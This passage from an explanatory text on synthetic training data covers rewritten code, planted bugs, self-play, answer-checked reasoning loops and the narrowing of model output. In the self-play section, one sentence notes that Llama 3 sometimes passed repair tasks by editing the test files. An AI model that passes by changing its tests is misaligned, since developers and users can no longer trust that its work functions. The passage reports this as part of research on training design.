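Much public code cannot run on its own because it depends on other files or on software that is not installed. In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) addressed this by rephrasing code, as others had done with web pages. They began with 41 million Python samples from The Stack v2, a collection of public source code. They discarded a tenth because they would not compile, and a third of the remainder because a linter scored them below 7 out of 10.

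Llama 3.3, the generator that REWIRE used, then rewrote the remaining 24 million samples twice. The first rewrite applied a style guide, adding documentation and clearer names. The second made each program self-contained, replaced slow algorithms with faster ones, and turned trivial snippets into instructive examples. The resulting dataset, SwallowCode, has 16.1 billion tokens.

To test SwallowCode, a set of filtered and rewritten Python code, researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 3.1 8B for 50 billion tokens, of which 16 percent were Python and the rest mostly ordinary text in several languages. Only the Python changed between runs. The model trained on SwallowCode scored 17.0 percentage points higher on HumanEval than the one trained on Stack-Edu, a set of organic code that a classifier had selected for educational value. Most of the gain came from the rewriting. The two filters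 together added one or two points, the style rewrite seven to nine, and the second rewrite another five or six. When the runs started from Qwen2-7B instead, the advantage over Stack-Edu was 10.3 points.

Rewriting was also a better use of the large model than grading. When Fujii and colleagues had Llama 3.3 grade the samples and then removed the poor ones, the HumanEval score rose by less than a point. Rewriting needed only 22 percent more computing power than grading.

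SwallowCode is an example of grounded generation more than of verification. Its pipeline checked the original samples with a compiler and a linter but did not test whether the rewritten programs worked. The gains therefore came from clearer code and from whatever Llama 3.3 knew about good algorithms. Some of the gains may also come from a format shared with HumanEval, as with phi-1, though Fujii and colleagues found none of HumanEval's problems in SwallowCode.

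The one clear drawback of the style rewrite was a drop of about 10 points on MBPP, another set of short Python exercises. MBPP's tests call functions by specific, often unconventional names, and the model had learned to use tidier ones, so the tests could not find its functions. Fujii and colleagues decided that this hid the model's real ability and dropped MBPP from their evaluation. But giving a function a different name from the one requested is also a mistake. Fujii and colleagues acknowledge that the data may reflect Llama 3.3's preferences in naming and in choosing solutions.

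### Bugs planted in real repositories

Most programming work happens in large repositories rather than in single functions. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems that users reported in 12 Python projects. For each problem, a model has to edit the project so that its tests pass. Training tasks of this kind are scarce because few changes to public code come with both a problem report and a test.

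Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, created bugs by breaking working code. An AI agent installed 128 popular Python repositories and ran their tests, and the researchers checked the installation steps. They made many small changes to each repository and kept the ones that caused a previously passing test to fail. This produced 50,137 bugs for about $1,360 and about 20 hours of one person's time. A model also wrote a problem report, like those users post, for each bug used in training.

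Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a stronger model, then tried to repair 8,686 of the bugs and succeeded in 36 percent of its attempts. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 Coder, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 5,016 of the successful attempts. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 6.8 percent to 40.2 percent, the best for an open-weight model at the time. Claude scored 58.2 percent. The researchers used tests to confirm first that each bug was real and later that each repair worked. They used no more than three repairs of any one bug, because they found that repeating the easy ones made the fine-tuned model worse.

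They also compared ways of making bugs, using a smaller student with 7 billion parameters and 507 successful repairs of each kind.

| How the bug arose | Changes that broke a test | Typical lines changed | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model asked to insert a bug | 56.0% | 3 | 5.7% |
| Random edit by a program | 40.2% | 5 | 8.6% |
| Model rewrote a function from its description | 35.0% | 24 | 8.8% |
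| Model undid a real past change | 33.8% | 14 | 9.2% |

The last three scores are too close to rank. The first is lower, although bugs of that kind passed the same check and were the easiest to produce. A model asked for a bug produced small, artificial ones. When it rewrote a function without trying to break it, any bugs were genuine mistakes, and the student model learned more from these.

Researchers disagree on whether SWE-smith's bugs are as useful as real ones. Yang, Lieret and colleagues trained a student model on about 500 successful repairs of SWE-smith bugs, and it scored 28.2 percent, roughly eight points above a model trained on a similar number from SWE-Gym, a set of 2,400 real problems. But the two models used different agent software. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) made a controlled comparison and found SWE-smith slightly worse than SWE-Gym, although SWE-smith has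 about 20 times as many tasks. Training on that paper's own large collection of real problems raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 22.0 to 64.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified. This starting model was much better than the one used for SWE-smith, so the 64.0 percent is not comparable with SWE-smith's 40.2 percent.

### One model that plants and repairs bugs

SWE-smith's student model learned from a stronger model's repairs. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained a single 32-billion-parameter model without a teacher. The model alternated between planting bugs and repairing them, and reinforcement learning improved it at both. It received only repositories with their dependencies installed, without problem reports or instructions for running the tests.

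To plant a bug, the model worked out how to run the tests, broke the code, and removed or weakened the tests that would have exposed the bug. Automatic checks confirmed that the tests passed before the change and failed after it. To repair the code, the model received the deleted tests as a description of what the code should do. The original test files were restored before scoring, so the model could not succeed by editing them, as Llama 3 sometimes could.

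The reward for planting a bug depended on s, the share of repair attempts that succeeded:

- 1 − 1.8s if some attempts succeeded and others failed;
- −0.8 if all of them succeeded or all failed;
- −1 if the bug failed the automatic checks.

The reward was 0.55 for a bug that the model repaired one time in four, and 0.1 for one that it repaired half the time. This was meant to keep the bugs difficult but possible to repair, though rewarding every valid bug equally worked almost as well.

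Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and harder tasks. Wei and colleagues also trained the same model in the same repositories on human-written problem reports and tests, and it did worse throughout training. This is strong evidence that synthetic tasks can be better than organic ones. But the repositories were still organic, and Wei and colleagues point out that a person with only a Python interpreter could learn every detail of the language but not what real projects contain.

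They also found narrowing when the instructions simply asked for a bug. The model settled on trivial one-line edits, such as changing a 0 to a 1, and training on these bugs helped least. Telling the model to remove large pieces of code worked better, and mixing such removals with reversals of real past changes worked best.

*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) tracked this kind of drift in a model of 7 billion parameters working on short Python tasks. The model got better at repairing unfamiliar bugs at first and then got worse, especially on bugs that people had written or edited. The planted bugs did make tests fail, but they had become difficult in ways that ordinary bugs are not.

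To counter this, they gave the model 900 reference bugs. Some came from people, some from people editing a model's faulty code, and the rest were mistakes made by two models. They rewarded the model for planting bugs that resembled the references, and mixed the references into repair practice. Ordinary self-play had raised the average repair rate from 25.8 to 29.1 percent. Mixing alone brought it to 29.5, the similarity reward alone to 30.9, and the two together to 36.1. As few as 50 reference bugs helped.

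Most of the improvement was on bugs that models had made. The repair rate rose from 8.7 to 21.3 percent for one of the two models and from 12.6 to 21.3 percent for the other. On bugs that people had planted in human-written code, it rose only from 63.7 to 65.0 percent, a difference of fewer than two of the 127 test problems. With only human-written references, the rate on these planted bugs reached 67.5 percent. The reference set seems to determine which bugs the student gets better at fixing, so a developer would have to choose it with the eventual users in mind.

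*SWE-growth* (November 2026) reintroduces a teacher, a model stronger than the student. It trains the bug-planting model to produce bugs that the teacher can repair but the student often cannot. The method reached 32.0 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, 2.8 points more than self-play without the teacher.

### How many different bugs a model can think of

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-at-Scale*, measured narrowing in planted bugs directly. They had models write 200 bugs for each of 50 files and counted how many of the usable ones were distinct. When they simply asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general model, for bugs, 61.7 percent of the usable ones were distinct. Its bug types had an entropy of 1.22 bits per file, about the same as for 2.3 equally common types.

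For their own generator, they fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 13,407 real repairs from 688 repositories, training it to turn the repaired code back into the faulty version a programmer had originally written. Of its bugs, 88.3 percent were distinct, and their types had an entropy of 2.06 bits, equivalent to about 4.2 equally common types.

Raising the temperature was a poor substitute for this training. The variety of bugs peaked at a temperature of about 0.6 and was lower at 1.0. The share of usable bugs fell from 69 percent at a temperature of 0 to 23 percent at 1.0. The bugs did become more varied when Chen and colleagues kept the number of training examples at 2,000 but drew them from 100 repositories instead of 5.

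Experienced engineers compared these bugs with real ones and judged the synthetic bug more likely to occur in practice 56 percent of the time. The synthetic bugs were also harder to solve. Four recent models solved 70 to 97 percent of SWE-bench Verified, which is now too easy to separate strong models, but only 32 to 48 percent of the new tasks. Chen and colleagues did not train a model on these tasks, so it is not yet known whether their extra variety makes models better at programming.

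Code that people write with AI assistants has become less varied too, but unevenly. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 public Python programs submitted to machine-learning competitions since 2019. Many set a random seed, a number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. Almost any number will do, but by May 2026, 91.9 percent of the programs with a seed used 42, which was already popular among programmers as a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. The share rose by 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT's release and by about 1.2 points a month afterwards.

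The programs' wording also became more alike, mostly in variable names and in routine code for loading data and drawing charts. Burtch found no such trend in the methods that competitors chose. Within competitions, more signs of AI-written code went with more similar wording. The link with similar methods was about half as strong, so methods may have converged a little. Burtch attributes the difference to people telling the assistant which algorithm they want and leaving the rest to its defaults. Tests would not discourage relying on those defaults, because a program with a random seed of 42 passes as easily as one with a seed of 7.

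## Mathematical solutions that are checked

The usual check on a worked mathematical solution looks only at the final answer, whereas a test suite runs a program on several inputs. A model asked for the area of a square with sides of 4 metres could wrongly add up the four sides, get 16, and still pass. Developers accept this because comparing two numbers takes almost no computation and lets a model write its own training data. The model attempts each problem many times, the developer trains it on the attempts whose final answer is right, and the improved model tries the problems again.

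### Reasoning that reached the right answer

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues built an early version of this loop in *STaR* (2022). They showed GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, about ten worked examples and had it write out its reasoning and an answer for every question in a training set. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-J on the reasoning that led to right answers, then had the new model attempt all the questions again.

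A question that the model never gets right adds nothing to the training data, so the loop stalls when the model stops solving new questions. To get past this, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the right answer as a hint, had it write reasoning that led to that answer, and removed the hint from the training example. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 60.0 percent after training to answer directly, 68.8 with the loop, and 72.5 with the loop and hints. GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, scored 73.0. On the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, the loop raised the score from 3.1 to 10.1 percent, and hints added only half a point. Fewer than three in ten of the GSM8K training problems ever produced usable reasoning.

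Guessing is a bigger problem when there are few possible answers. Suppose a model works out 40 percent of a set of five-way multiple-choice questions properly and guesses on the rest. It guesses right on another 12 percent, so nearly a quarter of the solutions with correct answers have unsound reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling at a higher temperature to collect more solutions produced more right answers from bad reasoning, and that models trained on the results did worse.

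A formal proof checker such as Lean closes this gap by checking every step. Zelikman and colleagues point to earlier work that trained a theorem prover through a similar loop. But that method needed problems already translated into Lean, a second model to judge partial proofs, and a prover already trained on a large body of mathematics.

### Three rounds with PaLM 2

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) ran a simpler loop, ReST-EM, on the much larger PaLM 2 models in *Beyond Human Data*. They left out the hints, which had led to many right answers with wrong reasoning in their early trials.

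In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition problems from MATH and 64 solutions to each of 2,342 introductory programming tasks from APPS. Tests checked the programs. The researchers kept at most ten correct solutions per problem because easy problems would otherwise have crowded out hard ones, as they did in the example of a thousand candidate programs. Like Zelikman and colleagues, they started each round of fine-tuning from the original model.

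On MATH, the largest model scored 41 percent after the second round and 41.9 after the third. A single round with three times as many solutions reached 40.3, so repeating the loop helped only slightly. On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and later rounds lowered scores on both APPS and HumanEval, while accuracy on the training problems kept rising at a steady rate. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, because every round reused the same problems and APPS has only about a third as many as MATH.

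The 2025 paper *Spend Wisely* describes a similar pattern, in which models trained on filtered rounds of constant size improved at first and then got worse. Making each round larger than the last mostly prevented the decline, though some of those models also got worse after very long fine-tuning.

Singh and colleagues trained a language model on either one human solution or one of its own solutions to each of about 5,000 MATH problems. It did better when trained on its own solutions, which they think is because those are closer to what it would write anyway. They found no sign that training on its own solutions reduced the variety of its answers. When they allowed several attempts per problem, the fine-tuned model beat the original at every number of attempts they tried, although its lead was usually largest at one.

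### How good the check has to be

Answer keys are reliable, but many other verifiers are not. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how many mistakes a verifier can let through before training on its selections fails. Suppose a generator labels examples yes or no and is wrong with probability p. The verifier keeps a right label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. Right labels outnumber wrong ones among the survivors if (1 − p)φ > pψ, which rearranges to

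p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

They call the right-hand side the breakdown point. With unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the examples that were kept is always right if the generator's error rate is below that point and always wrong if it is above.

The tests in the earlier programming example kept 90 percent of right solutions and 5 percent of wrong ones. This puts the breakdown point, the generator error rate above which most surviving solutions are wrong, at 94.7 percent, compared with 50 percent without a filter. A generator that is wrong 60 percent of the time is well below 94.7 percent. On the hard problems, the generator was wrong 95 percent of the time, which is slightly above it, so just under half of the surviving solutions were right.

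The sudden switch from perfect to useless occurs only when there are just two labels. In mathematics, wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so the right answer can still be the most common even when most attempts fail.

To test the theory, Feng and colleagues trained a small transformer to compute the eigenvalues of 5-by-5 matrices. Ordinary software can also compute these, so a perfect verifier was available. The transformer's answers were within 1 percent of the true values for 20 percent of the matrices. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was that close for 60 percent of the matrices. The candidate it rated most probable was that close for only 19 percent, so its ratings were a poor way to pick out the good answers.

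They then trained new models from scratch on the generator's output. A new model trained on 10 million unchecked examples, 50 times as many as the generator was trained on, still did worse than the generator. Filtering the examples with a perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. The new model matched the generator when the breakdown point was about 65 percent, which corresponds to keeping every good answer and just over half of the bad ones. The theory predicted that matching the generator would take a breakdown point near its error rate of 80 percent, so a cruder filter was enough in practice.

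A stronger model is not always a better verifier. Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 write news summaries, then trained new models on a selection of them. Training on the summaries that Llama-2 rated most probable produced a model better than the generator. Selecting with Llama-3 worked no better than selecting at random, although Llama-3 wrote better summaries. The researchers think self-selection worked partly because the selected summaries were easy to learn. The generator had also trained on only an eighth of the articles, so the rest added new information.

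### Where repeated checking leads

Feng and colleagues considered one round of training. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied many rounds in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, using linear regression and a verifier that may be slightly inaccurate. The verifier accepts a data point only if it lies close enough to the verifier's own prediction.

Suppose models are estimating a number whose true value is 10, and the first model, trained on a few real observations, estimates it at 8. It generates observations with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1. The verifier is centred on 10.5 and accepts anything from 8.5 to 12.5. It rejects most of the observations, and the average of those it accepts, 9.14, becomes the next model's estimate. With unlimited samples, the following three estimates are 9.58, 9.83 and 10.00.

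The model is now almost exactly right, but the procedure continues. The verifier still rejects more low observations than high ones, so the estimate rises to 10.12, reaches about 10.4 by the tenth round and settles at 10.5, where the rejections on both sides balance. This is still much better than the first estimate of 8, but if the model had started at 9.7, the loop would have made it worse.

Yi and colleagues prove a general version. If θ₀ is the first model's parameters, θₖ the parameters after k rounds and θ_c the verifier's centre, then

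E‖θₖ − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ · E‖θ₀ − θ_c‖² + sampling noise,

where ρ is a number below 1. Each round therefore shrinks the first term, which measures the model's distance from the verifier's centre. The noise also disappears if the batches of accepted data keep growing. What remains is the verifier's own view, whatever the original data had shown. A stricter verifier gets the model there faster but does not change the destination. Without a verifier, ρ is 1, so nothing pulls the model in any direction.

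In Li, Sun and Deng's terms, the model learns the information that the verifier's verdicts add over many rounds, but it also learns the verifier's mistakes.

Yi and colleagues tested how much a verifier can improve an image generator. They trained a generator on 500 pictures of handwritten digits, then had a second network pick the most realistic tenth of its output in each round. After 40 rounds, the generator's error score was 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on the full set of 60,000 real pictures. But the second network had trained on all 60,000 real pictures. Checking networks trained on fewer real pictures produced smaller gains, and the weakest made the generator level off early or get worse. Checking also reduced variety somewhat, because it disproportionately rejected digits that were hard to draw.

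Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes a single true model, which may not exist for something like language. For mathematics, the closest thing to the verifier's centre is the answer key, including its blind spots. The key covers a fixed list of problems and is used to check only final answers, so a solution that computes a perimeter instead of an area passes when both are 16. This theory makes it unsurprising that ReST-EM levelled off after a few rounds on the same list.

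### Problems that a model can no longer solve

Checking answers against a key also doesn't measure how many ways a model can reach the answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) runs the same loop continuously, making successful attempts more probable and failed ones less probable after each batch. In 2025 this was the main method behind models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1.

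Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only to solve the same ones more reliably. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

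Suppose that before training, a model solves one problem in 10 percent of attempts and another in 2 percent. Its average success rate on a single attempt is 6 percent, but in 256 attempts it is almost certain to solve both problems at least once. If training raises the first rate to 80 percent and lowers the second to 0.1 percent, the single-attempt average rises to about 40 percent. But the chance of solving the second problem in 256 attempts falls to 23 percent, so pass@256, the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, falls from nearly 100 percent to about 61 percent.

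When k is large, a model that solves a problem one time in ten scores almost the same on it as a model that solves it nine times in ten. The score falls only if correct solutions to some problems have become so unlikely that hundreds of attempts are no longer enough to produce one. This is a loss of coverage, as when a generator stops drawing glasses, and it doesn't show up in the usual score, which is based on one attempt per problem.

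Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others and on MATH500, an easier set.

| Training steps | Competition problems, 1 attempt | Competition problems, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
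| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Other models showed the same pattern on code and on problems with diagrams. On the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 at least once, and its RLVR-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 programming problems, a trained model failed to solve four that its base model had solved, and solved one that its base model had not.

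With a thousand attempts, a model might reach a right answer by chance, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest competition problems, those the model solved less than 5 percent of the time. They first removed problems whose answers it could guess without any working. The base model had at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge. When they raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, it still solved fewer problems, so a preference for the likeliest words does not fully explain the narrowing. By contrast, a model of the same size distilled from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning beat its base model at every number of attempts tested.

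Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what RLVR can achieve, but their own figures are somewhat more favorable to RLVR. They compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, and after 150 steps three of them matched or slightly exceeded the base model's score at 256 attempts on the competition problems. Most of the drop in that score in their table came later, when the single-attempt score was hardly improving.

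### Whether the loss is avoidable

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute that late loss to continued training on problems the model can already solve. RLVR commonly takes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, a reasonable estimate of the success rate p is 1/8, and the chance that 256 attempts all fail is then about one in 700 trillion. Further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on the solutions it already favours. Only problems with no successes leave room to improve the score.

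Over 20 passes of training on MATH, the share of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16 to 64 percent, so by the end most of the training effort was going into problems it could already solve almost every time. On two harder benchmarks, continuing from the fifth pass to the twentieth raised the single-attempt score from 37.3 to 37.7 percent but lowered pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

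Chen, Zheng and colleagues argue that a falling total can hide real gains. Early in training, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but a larger number changed from solvable to unsolved. The gains may be partly luck, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has a 60 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row. In a more convincing experiment, they updated the model only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. They used this idea in a training method that weights each problem by how much it could still add to coverage, which improved average scores across a wide range of k.

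*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a different explanation for the conflicting results. It reports that reinforcement learning raises pass@128 above the base model's only when pretraining did not already cover the task heavily and the training problems are just beyond what the model can do. Yue and colleagues used school and competition mathematics, which pretraining covers well, so little was left to discover. In both replies, the narrowing comes more from the choice of problems than from the check itself.

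### Problems that a model sets itself

If the list of problems limits the loop, one remedy is to let the model add problems. But a newly invented problem has no answer key. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) got around this by having the model write small Python programs, since running a program on an input gives the right answer. Several of them had also worked on the study by Yue and colleagues.

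Each problem consists of a program, an input and the program's output. The model must predict the output from the program and input, find an input that makes the program produce a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples, some of which it cannot see. Python first runs each proposed program twice, to confirm that it works and gives the same result both times, and then checks the solutions.

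The model earns a reward for proposing problems as well as for solving them. As with the planted bugs in self-play SWE-RL, the reward for proposing a problem is highest when the model solves it only occasionally. To keep the problems varied, the prompt includes some earlier ones and an instruction to propose something different. Training started from a single example, a program that returns its input.

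With this training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model improved from 56.6 to 61.6 percent on an average of code benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 percent on mathematics, although the training included no mathematics problems. Its overall average of 50.4 beat every comparable model trained on problems collected by people, the best of which scored 48.6. However, three of the models trained on human mathematics problems scored higher on mathematics, at 41.6 to 45.8, and Qwen's ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size scored 37.0. Part of the 15-point gain may therefore come from learning to answer questions in an orderly way, which the raw coding model had never been trained to do.

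"Zero data" describes only this last stage of training. The model had already learned Python and mathematics from a large body of organic text, and the interpreter supplied the answers. Unlike an answer key, the interpreter can check an unlimited number of new problems.

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, applied Yue and colleagues' test to two of these models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Again the trained models did better with few attempts and the base models with many, but the difference at many attempts was not statistically significant. Chae and colleagues suggest that the changing supply of problems preserves coverage better than a fixed list does. The proposed problems got harder during training, but the models' output became less varied, more so when solving problems than when proposing them.

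Chae and colleagues also argue formally that self-play cannot reach a solution that the base model gives zero probability. This limit excludes few solutions, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. The practical question is whether training can make a one-in-a-million solution common enough to turn up among eight attempts, and be rewarded, before the model has settled on others.

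## Instructions, comments and biographies written by models

Developers have no answer key for a joke, a comment under a video or a short biography, and they can't run it to see whether it works. They can compare such text with other text or have a model grade it, but they can't independently verify it. Tests and answer keys at least remove errors. Without them, a generator's habits enter the training data about as often as they appear in its output.

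### A few human tasks and a similarity filter

Instruction tuning trains a model that only continues text to carry out requests, using many examples of requests paired with good responses. In *Self-Instruct* (2022), Wang, Kordi and colleagues found a way to produce these examples with little human writing. They started from 175 tasks written by people and showed GPT-3 eight tasks at a time, usually six human-written ones and two of its own, as a guide for writing more. The new tasks were added to the pool used for later prompts, and GPT-3 also wrote the responses. The pool grew to about 52,000 instructions.

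To keep out near-copies, they rejected any instruction that scored 0.7 or more against an existing one on ROUGE-L. This measure finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides twice its length by the texts' combined length. "Write a short poem about autumn" and "Write a short poem about winter" share five of their six words and score 0.83, so the second would be rejected. "Compose a few verses describing fallen leaves" shares only one word with the first and scores 0.15, so it would be accepted, although it asks for much the same thing. "Write a short essay about inflation" would also be accepted, because it scores 0.67 against the first, just below the cutoff.

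Filters of this kind are still common. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) discards generated samples that overlap too much with one another or with the human examples in the prompt. Such filters limit repeated wording but cannot add kinds of tasks that the generator never produces.

### Time is a river

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They turned the responses into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and plotted them on a plane. Most responses fell into a large group that compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

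*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 15 newer models and used another model to label what each of the 750 responses compared time to. A river appeared in 604 responses (80.5 percent), a sculptor in 18.4 percent, a pickpocket in 16.4 percent and a weaver in 13.6 percent. Some responses gave several metaphors. Of the 617 that gave only one, 85 percent used the river.

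Someone who drew ten of those 617 responses at random would have about a one-in-five chance of getting only river metaphors. A developer who asked the same models for a million metaphors would get about 850,000 about rivers, because a larger sample has the same proportions. Deleting duplicates would shrink the collection, but most of what remained would still be river metaphors, worded differently.

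Schaeffer and colleagues also labelled 2,150 of the original study's responses, from 43 models, and found the river in 90.2 percent and weaving in 3.3 percent. They conclude that the responses contained one dominant idea and many rare ones, rather than the two clusters Jiang and colleagues described. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so it makes models look more alike than most of the other topics would.

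People have compared time to a river since antiquity, but it is unclear how often they would do so if asked for a metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human metaphors, but dropped it because they suspected language models had written most of the submissions.

### How alike the models are

The main experiment in *Artificial Hivemind* used 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as requests for a motto or a product description. Each model answered each request 50 times, and Jiang and colleagues measured how similar the answers' embeddings were, on a scale where unrelated texts score near 0 and identical ones score 1. In 79 percent of cases, a model's 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Two Qwen models answered the request for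 a motto with the same sentence.

For comparison, randomly paired answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues object that those pairs mostly answer different requests, so they share neither topic nor format. They compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the level of the least similar pairs of models. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61 percent of the original study's same-request pairs, even though that study used a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models do repeat themselves, but scores above 0.8 are only two to three times as common as in this stricter baseline. Jiang and colleagues, in a more cautiously worded version of their paper, describe the random pairs as only a reference for the scale.

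Researchers don't yet know why different companies' models converge. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data pipelines or contamination by synthetic text as possible causes, but they tested neither. Habits can spread through training data, as creature metaphors did through OpenAI's products, but models trained on the same web pages would resemble one another even without synthetic text.

Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and compared them with scores from language models, including reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences. The models' scores matched the human ratings less closely when the responses were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them. A developer who keeps only the responses that a model scores highest may therefore discard many that people like just as much, which would narrow the data further.

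### Asking for something different

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) collected a billion short descriptions of people from web text so that developers could put a different persona into each prompt. These personas serve the same purpose as the lists of topics and audiences used to generate phi-1's textbooks.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested a simpler version, which told every model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The persona changed the wording much more clearly than the ideas. They measured variety by effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary. Averaged over the twelve topics, it rose from 17 to 29 within a single model's responses and from 44 to 120 when they pooled all the models. The most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the responses that a labelling model could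 classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the labelling model failed to classify about twice as many responses as before.

*Verbalized Sampling* (2025) proposes asking for several answers at once, each with its probability. The prompt "Tell me a joke about coffee" becomes "Write five jokes about coffee and give the probability of each". In creative writing, this increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking directly. The metaphors about time suggest that it might work even if the stated probabilities are inaccurate, because a model that writes five metaphors has to go beyond its first choice. Some models had listed several metaphors without being asked to, and 26 of the 37 comparisons in the data appeared only in those lists.

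### Several generators

Another remedy is to combine models with different habits. Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, using models to write comments on about 7,500 YouTube videos. The human comments on these videos date from 2018 and 2019, before language models could have written many of them. The researchers used 35 models from nine companies and had either one model or up to about 15 comment on each video.

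In some runs, the prompts also told the models what to comment on. Tripto and colleagues got these instructions by clustering the human comments. For a phone review, one cluster might contain technical comparisons and another might contain short jokes that regular viewers would recognise.

A single model's comments covered 73 percent of the themes in the human comments, weighted by how common each theme was. Several models covered 78 percent, and a single model with instructions covered 92 percent. Using several models instead of one with the instructions made no clear difference to this score. The instructions were based on the human comments that the models were meant to imitate, so much of the gain comes from information that people supplied. For newer videos, a model proposed the topics from the video's description, without seeing any comments. Several models then covered 94 percent of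 the themes for news, up from 77 percent without instructions. For technology, coverage rose only from 91 to 92 percent.

Using several models helped more with tone, such as the mixture of emotions, humour and sarcasm. It also reduced repeated wording from 0.55 for a single model to 0.35, on a measure where people scored 0.07. Sampling settings meant to make one model more varied raised its repetition to 0.90. As the sets of comments grew, the models' variety fell faster than people's. Two raters who read ten comments at a time rated the best synthetic sets nearly as diverse as human ones, but less natural (3.6 against 4.3 out of 5).

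Tripto and colleagues then asked whether the comments would be useful as training data. They joined short comments into longer documents and applied filters like those developers use on pretraining data, which remove near-duplicates, unreadable text and text with unusual perplexity. The filters removed the least text from the human comments and from those of several models with instructions. Passing the filters is only a proxy for usefulness, since nobody pretrained a model on the result, and the filters favour structured, informative text over ordinary conversation.

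In a more direct test, researchers trained a small classifier to recognise emotions in human comments. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of an emotion's cases that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that emotion. A perfect score is 1.

| Training comments | Average of all classes | Fear | Anger | Disgust | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
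| One model | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Several models | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Several models with instructions | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Human and generated together | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

The classifier improved most on fear, where training on comments from even a single model worked better than training on human comments. Developers who know that a class is rare can generate more examples of it. But results for disgust were worse with every purely synthetic set, and results for surprise never matched those from human data. When human comments were scarce, adding generated ones brought the classifier close to the performance of one trained on all the human data.

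### Skills that improve and skills that fade

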